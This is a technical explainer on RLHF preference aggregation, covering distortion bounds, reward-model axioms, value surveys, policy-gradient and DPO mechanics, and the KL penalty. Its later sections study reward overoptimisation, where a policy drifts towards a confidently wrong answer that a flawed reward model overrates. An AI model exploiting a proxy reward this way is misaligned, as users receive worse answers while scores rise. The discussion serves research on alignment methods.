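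These examples assume that one person's 10 units can be weighed against another's 3. Many economists reject this. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that such comparisons have no scientific basis, and Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that they have no meaning. The economist John Harsanyi defended them. Anyone who sides with Robbins and Arrow can still object that the reward model ignores a minority, but can't say that it chose the answer with lower total welfare.

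Even those who accept the comparison should be careful with its units, which measure how consistently a person chooses. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 10-unit preference for B over A means that someone would choose A about once in 22,000 times, but a person can be that consistent about something that hardly matters to them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic algorithm can always rank answers by average utility from pooled comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. This is because populations with different best answers can produce the same percentages of choices.

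### How much utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible damage by a method's distortion. This is the best average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 5 means that users might get a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

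Utilities in their model run from 0 to 1. Each person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(s(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $s$ is the sharpness of their choices. At $s=1$, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time. At $s=5$ they do so 99% of the time. The bounds depend on one quantity:

$$c(s) = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

It is 1.08 at $s=1$, 2.53 at $s=5$ and 5.00 at $s=10$. In the table, Nash learning is the method from the previous section that looks for a policy no rival can beat more than half the time.

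| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $s$ for large $s$, at most $c(s)^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $s$, or without any bound |
| Nash learning | $c(s)$ | $c(s)$ |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least $c(s)$ | At least $c(s)$ |

The unbounded case can occur if the developer draws the two answers in a pair together rather than independently. Alipour and Goyal (2026) later proved in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that the Borda rule's distortion is at most $2c(s)$ when voters rank all the options. For sharp choices this is a large improvement, from 25 to 10 at $s=10$.

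The last row of the table holds because different populations can produce the same comparison data. In Gölz and colleagues' proof, a small minority values one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The majority values the special answer at 0 and every other answer at a tiny positive amount. With the right group sizes, every answer wins half of its comparisons, so the data cannot identify the special answer, even though its average utility is $c(s)$ times that of each other answer.

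Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, but it wouldn't help in the 60/40 example. A beats B 57% of the time, so the Nash policy always gives A too. Dividing the utilities by 10 puts them on the 0-to-1 scale with $s=10$. If everyone values their less preferred answer at 0, A averages 0.18 and B averages 0.40, which is 2.2 times as much. If the majority instead values A at 1 and B at 0.7, the preferences are the same but the ratio falls to 1.4. Distortion therefore depends on where zero is set as well as on how people's units compare.

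### When the KL limit adds to the loss

Gölz and colleagues found that a KL limit can make bad scores more harmful, even though it keeps the policy near its starting point. The following numbers, with $s=5$, are adapted from their proof.

| Answer | Utility to 97.5% of people | Utility to 2.5% of people | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0 | 0.195 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.975 |

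Suppose people prefer X to Y 71% of the time. Both nearly always lose to Z, but Y wins 3.1% of the time, thanks to a few devoted supporters, and X wins 3.0%. If Z appears in the comparisons 500 times as often as X or Y, almost everything the reward model learns about X and Y comes from how they do against Z, so it scores Y slightly higher than X.

Without a KL limit this mistake does no harm, because the policy moves to Z, which is the best answer and has the highest score. But if the reference policy produces Z so rarely that training can't make it common within the KL budget, the policy has to choose between X and Y. It chooses Y, although X would give 7.8 times the average utility. Without a KL limit, RLHF at this sharpness could lose at most a factor of 6.4 in any population.

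The developer could fix this by comparing answers that the policy gives, by allowing a much larger KL budget, or by using Nash learning, which would choose X based on the contest between X and Y. The first changes the feedback, the second the optimisation and the third the voting rule, so neither the feedback nor the optimiser is the sole cause. Switching from PPO to DPO would not help, since both have the same distortion in this theory. Gölz and colleagues' construction needs a large mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy, and they leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

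### Rules that respect unanimous preferences

Instead of adding up utilities, one can judge a voting rule by axioms, which are conditions it should always meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests rules against two. Pareto optimality requires the rule to rank one answer above another if every person does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to choose the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists and the reward model can represent it.

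The Borda count meets the first condition but not the second when scores are unrestricted. Ge and colleagues showed that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, reward models trained with Bradley–Terry fitting or a wide class of similar losses can fail both.

A reward model trained on the choices of people who disagree can give a higher score to an answer that all of them would reject. Suppose that 60% of annotators like detail and 40% dislike it, that all of them slightly prefer a warmer tone, and that they always pick the answer they like better. In one pair, the first answer has one more unit of detail, and 60% choose it. In another, the first answer has three more units of detail and one more of warmth, and again 60% choose it. To predict 60% for both pairs, the model must score the first answer 0.41 higher each time, which requires a weight of 0.41 on detail and −0.81 on warmth.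 If two answers differ only in warmth, the model then scores the colder one higher.

In this small example, enough direct comparisons of warm and cold answers would correct the mistake. Ge and colleagues' proof is stronger because the model fails even when every pair receives the same number of comparisons. They also designed a rule, based on Copeland's, that satisfies both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that can learn from incomplete rankings and cycles, and reports fewer violations of both axioms than with the linear Bradley–Terry model.

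Real reward models adjust their features during training, so they have more freedom than this theory allows. As Halpern and colleagues note, a good ranking also doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the policy depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores and on the reference policy.

### How far people differ

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and picked one of four replies to each. Three of the replies came from a hand-edited set, with one at each end of a scale of values and one balanced between them. The main analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

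People's choices varied widely within every country, while the answers of 21 language models did not. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of participants leaned at least as far towards both as the least extreme model results. This figure measures how unusual the models were compared with the public, not whether the other 59% would dislike a typical answer. The researchers had also written the replies to bring out differences in values, so ordinary pairs of answers would probably divide people less.

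The narrow range of model answers makes disagreement hard to learn from. If neither reply to the grieving user mentions faith, an annotator can't express a preference for one that does. In 60% to 80% of cases, a model asked for four replies produced none that favoured traditional values, or none that favoured security. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values with a demographically balanced group of annotators, even though its replies came from 21 models. They tried to teach models each set of values using prompting, supervised training, DPO and GRPO, but none of the four methods worked well with PRISM's replies.

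The researchers then asked a single model to write four replies representing diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60% on average, and the new replies substantially improved the results of all four training methods. This is some of the more direct evidence that feedback can be the bottleneck, though it comes from teaching a model particular values and might not apply to general helpfulness.

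The team used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 sets of replies, so researchers can see where annotators disagree.

### What the remedies gain

The most obvious remedy is to give different people different answers. In the 60/40 example, always giving A yields an average gain of 1.8 units over each person's less preferred answer, and always giving B yields 4.0. Giving each group the answer it prefers yields 5.8, which is more than any policy that treats everyone the same can achieve.

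*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) trains one policy that takes account of a user's groups, which can overlap. The method needs only one comparison per person and gives each group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. In a test on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. A group with 1% of users needs about 100 times as many people in the total sample as the full population does. If the groups don't predict what people want, the worst-case guarantee is no better than it would be without them.

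Personalised reward models don't need groups chosen in advance. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a small set of shared scoring functions, perhaps one that rewards warmth and another brevity, and a set of weights for each annotator. The training loss is the usual one, except that each comparison uses the weights of the person who made it. The developer therefore has to record who made each comparison and collect enough comparisons from each person to estimate their weights.

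A max-min objective keeps one policy for everyone but maximises the average utility of the worst-off group. In the 60/40 example, the policy would give A 77% of the time, and each group would get 2.3 units on average. Each group does better than it would if the policy always gave the other group's preferred answer, but the overall average is well below the 4.0 from always giving B. The result again depends on the units, because max-min would give A half the time if we rescaled both groups' preferences to the same strength.

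Finer ratings can provide the missing information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, a model trained by ordinary regression on utility ratings learns the average utility of each answer. In the example, such a model would choose B if both groups used the rating scale in the same way. Developers lose some information about how strongly people feel when they reduce graded preferences to wins and losses.

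*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) examines how many people a developer has to ask. Thirty-nine Thai crowd workers answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, and the researchers used the answers of up to 20 of them to predict the spread of answers among the other 19. They compared a model trained for the task with a simple method that averages people's answers and adjusts the result towards a prior guess. To predict equally well, the trained model needed 44% fewer people than the simple method with five-point ratings and 54% fewer with 11-point ratings, but almost as many with yes-or-no answers.

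The difference arises because averaging discards information. To estimate how many people would answer +3 or higher, averaging counts only how many in the sample did, so it treats a +2 the same as a −5. A trained model can learn that many +2s usually mean more +3s in the wider population. Kagrecha and colleagues predicted survey answers and didn't train a policy, so the effect on a chatbot is still unknown.

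Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on HH-RLHF, which combines comparisons made for helpfulness with others made for harmlessness. The annotators here differed in their instructions rather than their values, but the same problem arises because the reward model's input doesn't show which instruction applied. The team measured how often each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

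| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using a cautious low estimate | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain came from judging each reply by a score near the bottom of its predicted range, not from predicting a range alone. Scoring this way penalises replies that one set of annotators would have rejected. It roughly halved the standard model's failures but lowered accuracy by two points. A rule like this suits safety better than taste, because it would also penalise any answer that a minority dislikes.

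### When one target is enough

People can disagree even when they want the same thing. Liu, Shi and Sun illustrate PRISM with a question about who is president of South Africa, for which the annotator preferred a reply naming Cyril Ramaphosa to one naming Jacob Zuma. If another annotator had picked Zuma, the developer would want to correct the label rather than represent that view. Researchers on the earlier summarisation project also agreed far more often after discussing their choices.

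Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pooled scores rank answers by average utility if people's utilities vary around each answer's average in the same way for every answer, and independently between answers. Ordinary random error can meet these conditions. Opinions about the Pell Grant don't, because they vary much more than opinions about a typical reply.

Random error can even help, because it makes the vote percentages depend partly on how much people care. If the people in the 60/40 example chose ten times less consistently, their preferences would count as 0.3 and 1 unit in the Bradley–Terry formula. B would then win 55% of comparisons and get the higher score, because mild preferences would produce near-even votes while strong ones would still produce clear majorities. For the same reason, the distortion bound $c(s)$ falls towards 1 as choices get noisier, although noisy choices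 take more labels to measure.

The survey data also give some support for a single target. In all five countries, people's preferences had one peak, near the balanced replies, rather than splitting into two opposed camps. A chatbot that gave balanced answers might satisfy many people, even if few thought it ideal.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) distinguishes between measurement error, ambiguous wording and real differences in values, but doesn't estimate how common each is. Siththaranjan and colleagues' ranges can't provide that estimate either, because they widen whether an annotator is careless or disagrees on principle. Asking the same person again would help tell these cases apart, since careless choices are more likely to change than choices based on settled values.

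When people disagree because a prompt is ambiguous, more context may remove the disagreement. If the grieving user mentions a funeral at their church, a single reward model can learn to favour the religious reply for that prompt and the secular one for others. People would then have to compromise only when the prompt gives no sign of what the user wants.

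## How much the choice of optimiser matters

After the developer chooses a score, an algorithm has to change the policy to raise that score. Most of the toy examples so far assumed a perfect optimiser, but real training moves in small steps and may stop well short of the best policy.

### One update, step by step

Take a policy that gives answer A to the bread question, the correct one, 30% of the time and answer B 70% of the time. The reward model scores A at 6 and B at 5. The algorithm samples an answer $y$, scores it, subtracts a baseline $b(x)$, and moves the policy's parameters in the direction

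$$g = \big(r_\phi(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The second factor is the direction that makes the sampled answer more likely. Lambert explains that multiplying it by a positive number raises the answer's probability and multiplying it by a negative number lowers it.

Suppose a policy gives answer A, which earns a reward of 6, 30% of the time and answer B, which earns 5, the other 70%. The policy has one adjustable number per answer, a logit, and gets its probabilities by exponentiating the logits and rescaling. With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, drawing A raises A's logit by 4.2 and drawing B lowers it by 1.5. The average change is +0.21, which is in the right direction, but 70% of draws move the logit in the wrong direction. If the algorithm first subtracts a baseline equal to the policy's average reward of 5.3, drawing A raises A's logit by 0.49 and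 drawing B raises it by 0.09. The average change is still +0.21, but the random variation is about 14 times smaller, so the algorithm without the baseline would need about 200 times as many samples for an equally precise estimate. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the general rule that a baseline adds no bias as long as it does not depend on the sampled answer.

B's logit falls by the same amount as A's rises, so an average step takes A from 30% to 39%.

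The plain version of this update is called REINFORCE, and the main algorithms differ mostly in their baselines. REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) draws several answers to each prompt and subtracts the average reward of the others from each answer's reward. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO weights the best one by 1 and GRPO by 1.73. If the best answer scores 0.01 and the others still score 0, RLOO's weight falls to 0.01 and GRPO's stays at 1.73.

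PPO gets its baseline from its value function, which Lambert notes is another large language model to train. He adds that simpler methods appealed partly because they don't need the memory it takes up. PPO also reuses each batch of answers for several updates, with a cap that removes the incentive to change a word's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%.

DPO skips the sampling. The best policy for a reward $r$ multiplies the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so the reward can be written in terms of that policy:

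$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the loss for DPO:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^{+} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^{+} \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^{-} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^{-} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

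If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, this loss is lowest when the policy gives A 76% of the time. A perfect optimiser would reach the same policy using a reward model that scores A one point higher than B.

### When accurate scores teach slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still leave the policy almost where it started. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Noam Razin and colleagues attribute this to low reward variance, which means that the answers the policy usually gives all get similar scores:

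$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

With two answers, A and B, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, where $p is the probability that the policy gives A and $\Delta$ is how much higher A scores than B. If the policy gives A 30% of the time and A leads by one point, the variance is 0.21. Cutting the lead to 0.1 points reduces the variance to 0.0021. Keeping the one-point lead but having the policy give A only 1% of the time reduces it to 0.0099. Accuracy is perfect in all three cases because A always scores higher.

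The paper proves that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as

$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}$$

This applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long, and the actual time can grow by more than the minimum does. In the two-answer example, if we ignore the KL penalty, a lead a tenth as large cuts the variance to a hundredth. That makes the minimum time 4.6 times as long, but training actually takes ten times as long.

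Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small, but training could still have started slowly and then progressed rapidly. Razin and colleagues ruled this out by proving that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the policy's improvement cannot speed up quickly.

They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that is wrong about almost every pair of answers. For example, a reward model might score the best of 100 possible answers far above the rest but rank the other 99 in reverse order. It ranks only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2%, yet training moves quickly to the best answer if the policy already gives it reasonably often. Training is much slower with a perfectly accurate model that gives nearly equal scores to all the likely answers.

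The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate reward models also assumes a policy with a separate logit for every answer, which no language model has.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO and used another reward model as the gold judge. They trained five proxy reward models on data with different shares of comparisons between the policy's own answers, and made a sixth by compressing the gold judge's scores without changing their ranking. All rewards were on the same scale.

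| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 0% own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold judge | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold judge, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed judge raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold judge directly. After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in gold reward was 0.83. The correlation between accuracy on the policy's own answers and that gain was −0.28, though there were only a handful of reward models and the artificial one pulled this figure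 down. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

The inaccurate proxies lost their advantage with longer training. With them, the gold reward stopped rising sooner than with accurate reward models and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

Another experiment trained several policies, with up to about 3 billion parameters, on four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion. The best reward model differed between policies. The least accurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own score the most, but this did not produce the highest gold reward.

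### Is the reward or the optimiser at fault?

If a reward model's only fault is that its scores are ten times too close together, a perfect optimiser with the same KL budget would reach the same policy as it would with correctly spaced scores. The resulting delay in training is therefore an optimisation problem. But the developer might remove it without changing the algorithm, for example by training the reward model to leave larger gaps between good and bad answers.

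In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues tried to remove the plateau by multiplying the scores, but the pattern did not change. They point out that when the true gradient is tiny, noise may dominate the estimate from sampled answers, and multiplying the scores enlarges that noise too. More samples per prompt might help. In theory, natural policy gradient would remove the plateau, but it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which means nearly eight quintillion entries for the Pythia model.

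Small gaps between reward scores don't affect best-of-N, because it uses only their ranking. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always the best choice for it. The same scores can be excellent for one optimiser and nearly useless for another, so low reward variance reflects a poor match between the scores, the policy and the algorithm.

Training can also plateau when the reward is accurate. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a simplified language model that solves multi-step problems and is rewarded only for the final answer. With ten options at each of eight steps, there are 100 million possible paths. The model still earns some reward by guessing, but a lucky answer provides almost no information about which steps were right. The paper proves that, beyond a certain length, the initial gradient shrinks exponentially with the number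 of steps. Better labels for the final answer would not help, though feedback on each step might.

### Fresh answers and stored ones

DPO avoids this kind of sampling problem, but its loss depends only on the answers in the dataset. Suppose the reference policy gives A 30% of the time, B 60% and a third answer, C, 10%. The stored comparisons cover only A and B, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If annotators prefer A 73% of the time, both of these policies minimise the loss:

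| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0 |
| First minimiser | 71% | 19% | 10% | 0.39 nats |
| Second minimiser | 8% | 2% | 90% | 1.80 nats |

DPO sets the ratio of A's probability to B's, and both policies have the correct ratio. The second policy gives A less often than before training, although annotators preferred A. An algorithm that samples fresh answers would draw C, score it and incur a penalty for the extra KL divergence. It would still need a sensible score for C, and a reward model trained on the same comparisons would have to extrapolate to produce one.

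In 2024 Yunhao Tang and co-authors tried to explain the performance gap between online and offline methods. That year two other groups, led by Shusheng Xu and Yuda Song, argued that DPO can fail when the data do not cover enough answers. In a counterexample from Song's group, a policy fits the preferences closely but lies far from the reference policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) object in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that nobody has shown that DPO would reach that policy. In the table, too, training from the reference policy might well find the first minimiser.

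Better use of stored data can reduce the coverage needed. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* explains that guarantees for ordinary DPO require data covering every policy it might choose, while those for cautious methods require coverage of only the target policy. Its method trains several models on separate parts of the dataset and favours answers that all of them rate highly. In tests on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, it improved on DPO without collecting new answers.

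### When RLHF and DPO reach different policies

DPO may not match RLHF even with unlimited comparisons of every answer. A real policy has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it cannot represent every possible set of probabilities. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then finds the closest fit its policy can represent, and that the choice of which answers to pair determines how closeness is measured.

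Their example has three answers with true scores of 1, 2 and 0. The policy gives each answer a third of the time, so its average score is 1. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, and raising the first answer's probability always lowers the second's. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the first answer's probability to fit them, which lowers the probability of the second answer, the best of the three.

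With $\beta = 5$, DPO on those comparisons cuts the average score to 0.94. Two-stage RLHF, with a reward model that has learned the true scores, raises it to 1.04. Neither the labels nor the size of the dataset causes the drop. DPO would also raise the score if the dataset contained equal numbers of all three pairs, so the developer could fix the problem by changing either the algorithm or the pairs. Gopalan and colleagues instead add variables to DPO's loss, and their version matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

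Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which method wins, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Tie | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy cannot | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

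RLHF does better than DPO when good answers are easier to recognise than to produce, because it can learn the right score and then find the best policy the model can represent. DPO does better when the reward model is the weak part. Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT as an example of unequal capacity, since it used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. When the reward model and policy have matching limitations, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO, which collects comparisons of fresh answers, can beat both. When only the policy is limited, online DPO can still do worse than RLHF.

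RLHF can also have an advantage when data is limited. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. DPO's error on this task is at least proportional to $d/M$, while a reward model fitted using only a few important features can achieve about $k\log d/M$. With 4,096 features, of which 10 matter, the second figure is about 49 times smaller, ignoring constants. The gap in real training could be much smaller, because ordinary reward-model training does not select features this way and a more practical version of the method has a slower guaranteed rate.

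### Comparing the losses

Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for DPO's loss, often reporting improvements. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested several on Mistral and Llama models and found that their strengths varied with the benchmark and the starting model.

Most of the reported advantages disappear when the losses are tuned equally. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) gave each loss the same starting model and tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. At their best settings, all the alternatives did about as well as DPO or worse.

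The largest remaining difference was between pairwise losses, such as DPO's, which widen the gap between two answers' scores, and pointwise losses, which raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's separately. Pairwise losses did better, mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute this to biases specific to each prompt, which a pairwise loss cancels because both answers share them.

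Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 losses, including DPO's, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with five runs each, using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. No other loss significantly beat DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but with so many comparisons that could have been luck. SimPO scored 11.5 points lower than DPO.

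A separate comparison included supervised fine-tuning, which trains on correct solutions without comparing answers, and methods that sample new answers. IPO, KTO and SimPO are variants of DPO, and SGRPO is a version of GRPO.

| Method | GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | GSM8K, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SGRPO, fresh answers | 58.0% | Not run |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
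| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points. Two other GRPO variants also used fresh answers but scored only 39.6% and 5.2%, so sampling did not guarantee a better result. At 7 billion, SimPO went from last place to first.

Li used one learning rate and one value of $\beta$ throughout instead of tuning each method. SimPO divides an answer's log-probability by its length, so a $\beta$ that suits DPO may not suit SimPO. Some of the differences came from answer format. An untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% when the marker accepted other formats. On a harder maths test, five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models in the table scored within 0.54 points of one another. None of these tests measured human preferences, so the 8.9-point gain may be weak evidence about performance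 in conversation.

Tuning the hyperparameters of one loss can matter more than switching to another loss. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models of five sizes with DPO, varying the learning rate and $\beta$. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the best version would beat the worst 84.5% of the time according to an LLM judge. DPO's gain over the starting model was 176 points, a win rate of 73.3%, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before training.

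A developer cannot find good settings by checking how well the policy fits held-out comparisons. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest held-out loss scored worst on chat benchmarks. At 4 billion parameters, the best learning rate for chat was a fifth of the best one for knowledge and reasoning tests. Short runs were more useful, since the ranking of settings after 20% to 30% of training gave a reasonable indication of the final ranking.

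Mahadik and colleagues also found that the best settings changed with the model's size and the dataset. A developer who compares two datasets by training on each with the same settings may therefore credit better data for a gain that arose because the settings happened to suit one dataset.

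## What the KL penalty does and does not prevent

One of the two settings in that sweep was the KL coefficient $\beta$. Developers usually justify the KL penalty as protection against overoptimisation, but it limits how far the policy can optimise for accurate scores as well as inaccurate ones.

### The policy that the penalty selects

Earlier examples found the best policy by multiplying each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling. To see why this works, take a single prompt, for which the objective is

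$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y) = \beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, both terms fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators don't add up to one, so let $Z$ be their sum and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

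The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and KL divergence is never negative, reaching zero only when the two policies match. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

Suppose the untrained chatbot answers the question about bread with a vague answer, C, 69% of the time, the correct answer, A, 30% of the time, and the confident wrong answer with storage tips, B, 1% of the time. The true values of C, A and B are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model correctly scores C at 0 and A at 1, but it scores B at 2.

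| KL coefficient $\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Share of A | Share of B | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 30% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 52% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 59% | 8% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 64% | 16% | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 2.64 | 35% | 64% | 1.62 | −0.29 |
| 0.1 | 4.59 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 2.00 | −1.00 |

The policy stays vague when $\beta$ is large and nearly always gives the wrong answer when $\beta$ is small. The best setting, between 0.5 and 0.7, yields a true value of about 0.51. A policy that always gave A would have a true value of 1.00 and a KL divergence of only 1.2 nats from the reference policy, but no value of $\beta$ produces it, because $\beta$ only sets the trade-off between proxy reward and distance from the reference policy.

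### Where the gold reward peaks

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall on real models. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge, so they could generate as many labels as they wanted. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-N, and tracked the gold reward.

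Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward, measured from the untrained policy, followed one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold reward rises and $b$ sets how soon it starts to fall. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak gold reward of $a^2/4b$ at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-N, and of $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning.

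If we measure each curve relative to its own peak, $a$ and $b$ cancel, so these figures hold for any reward model that the curves fit.

| KL divergence | Gold gain as a share of the peak, best-of-N | Gold gain as a share of the peak, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the peak's | 75% | 85% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Twice the peak's | 83% | 92% |
| Four times the peak's | 0% | 61% |
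| 7.4 times the peak's | Far below zero | 0% |

Going four times too far costs more than stopping four times too early, especially with best-of-N.

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, although proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

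Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improves the answer. Noise alone can't explain the decline, since normally distributed errors like those in the earlier table only slow the improvement.

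The KL divergence of best-of-N has a simple formula. Rank all possible answers by proxy reward, and let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given one. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ draws, its density is $Nu^{N-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$. The KL divergence is the average log of that density:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

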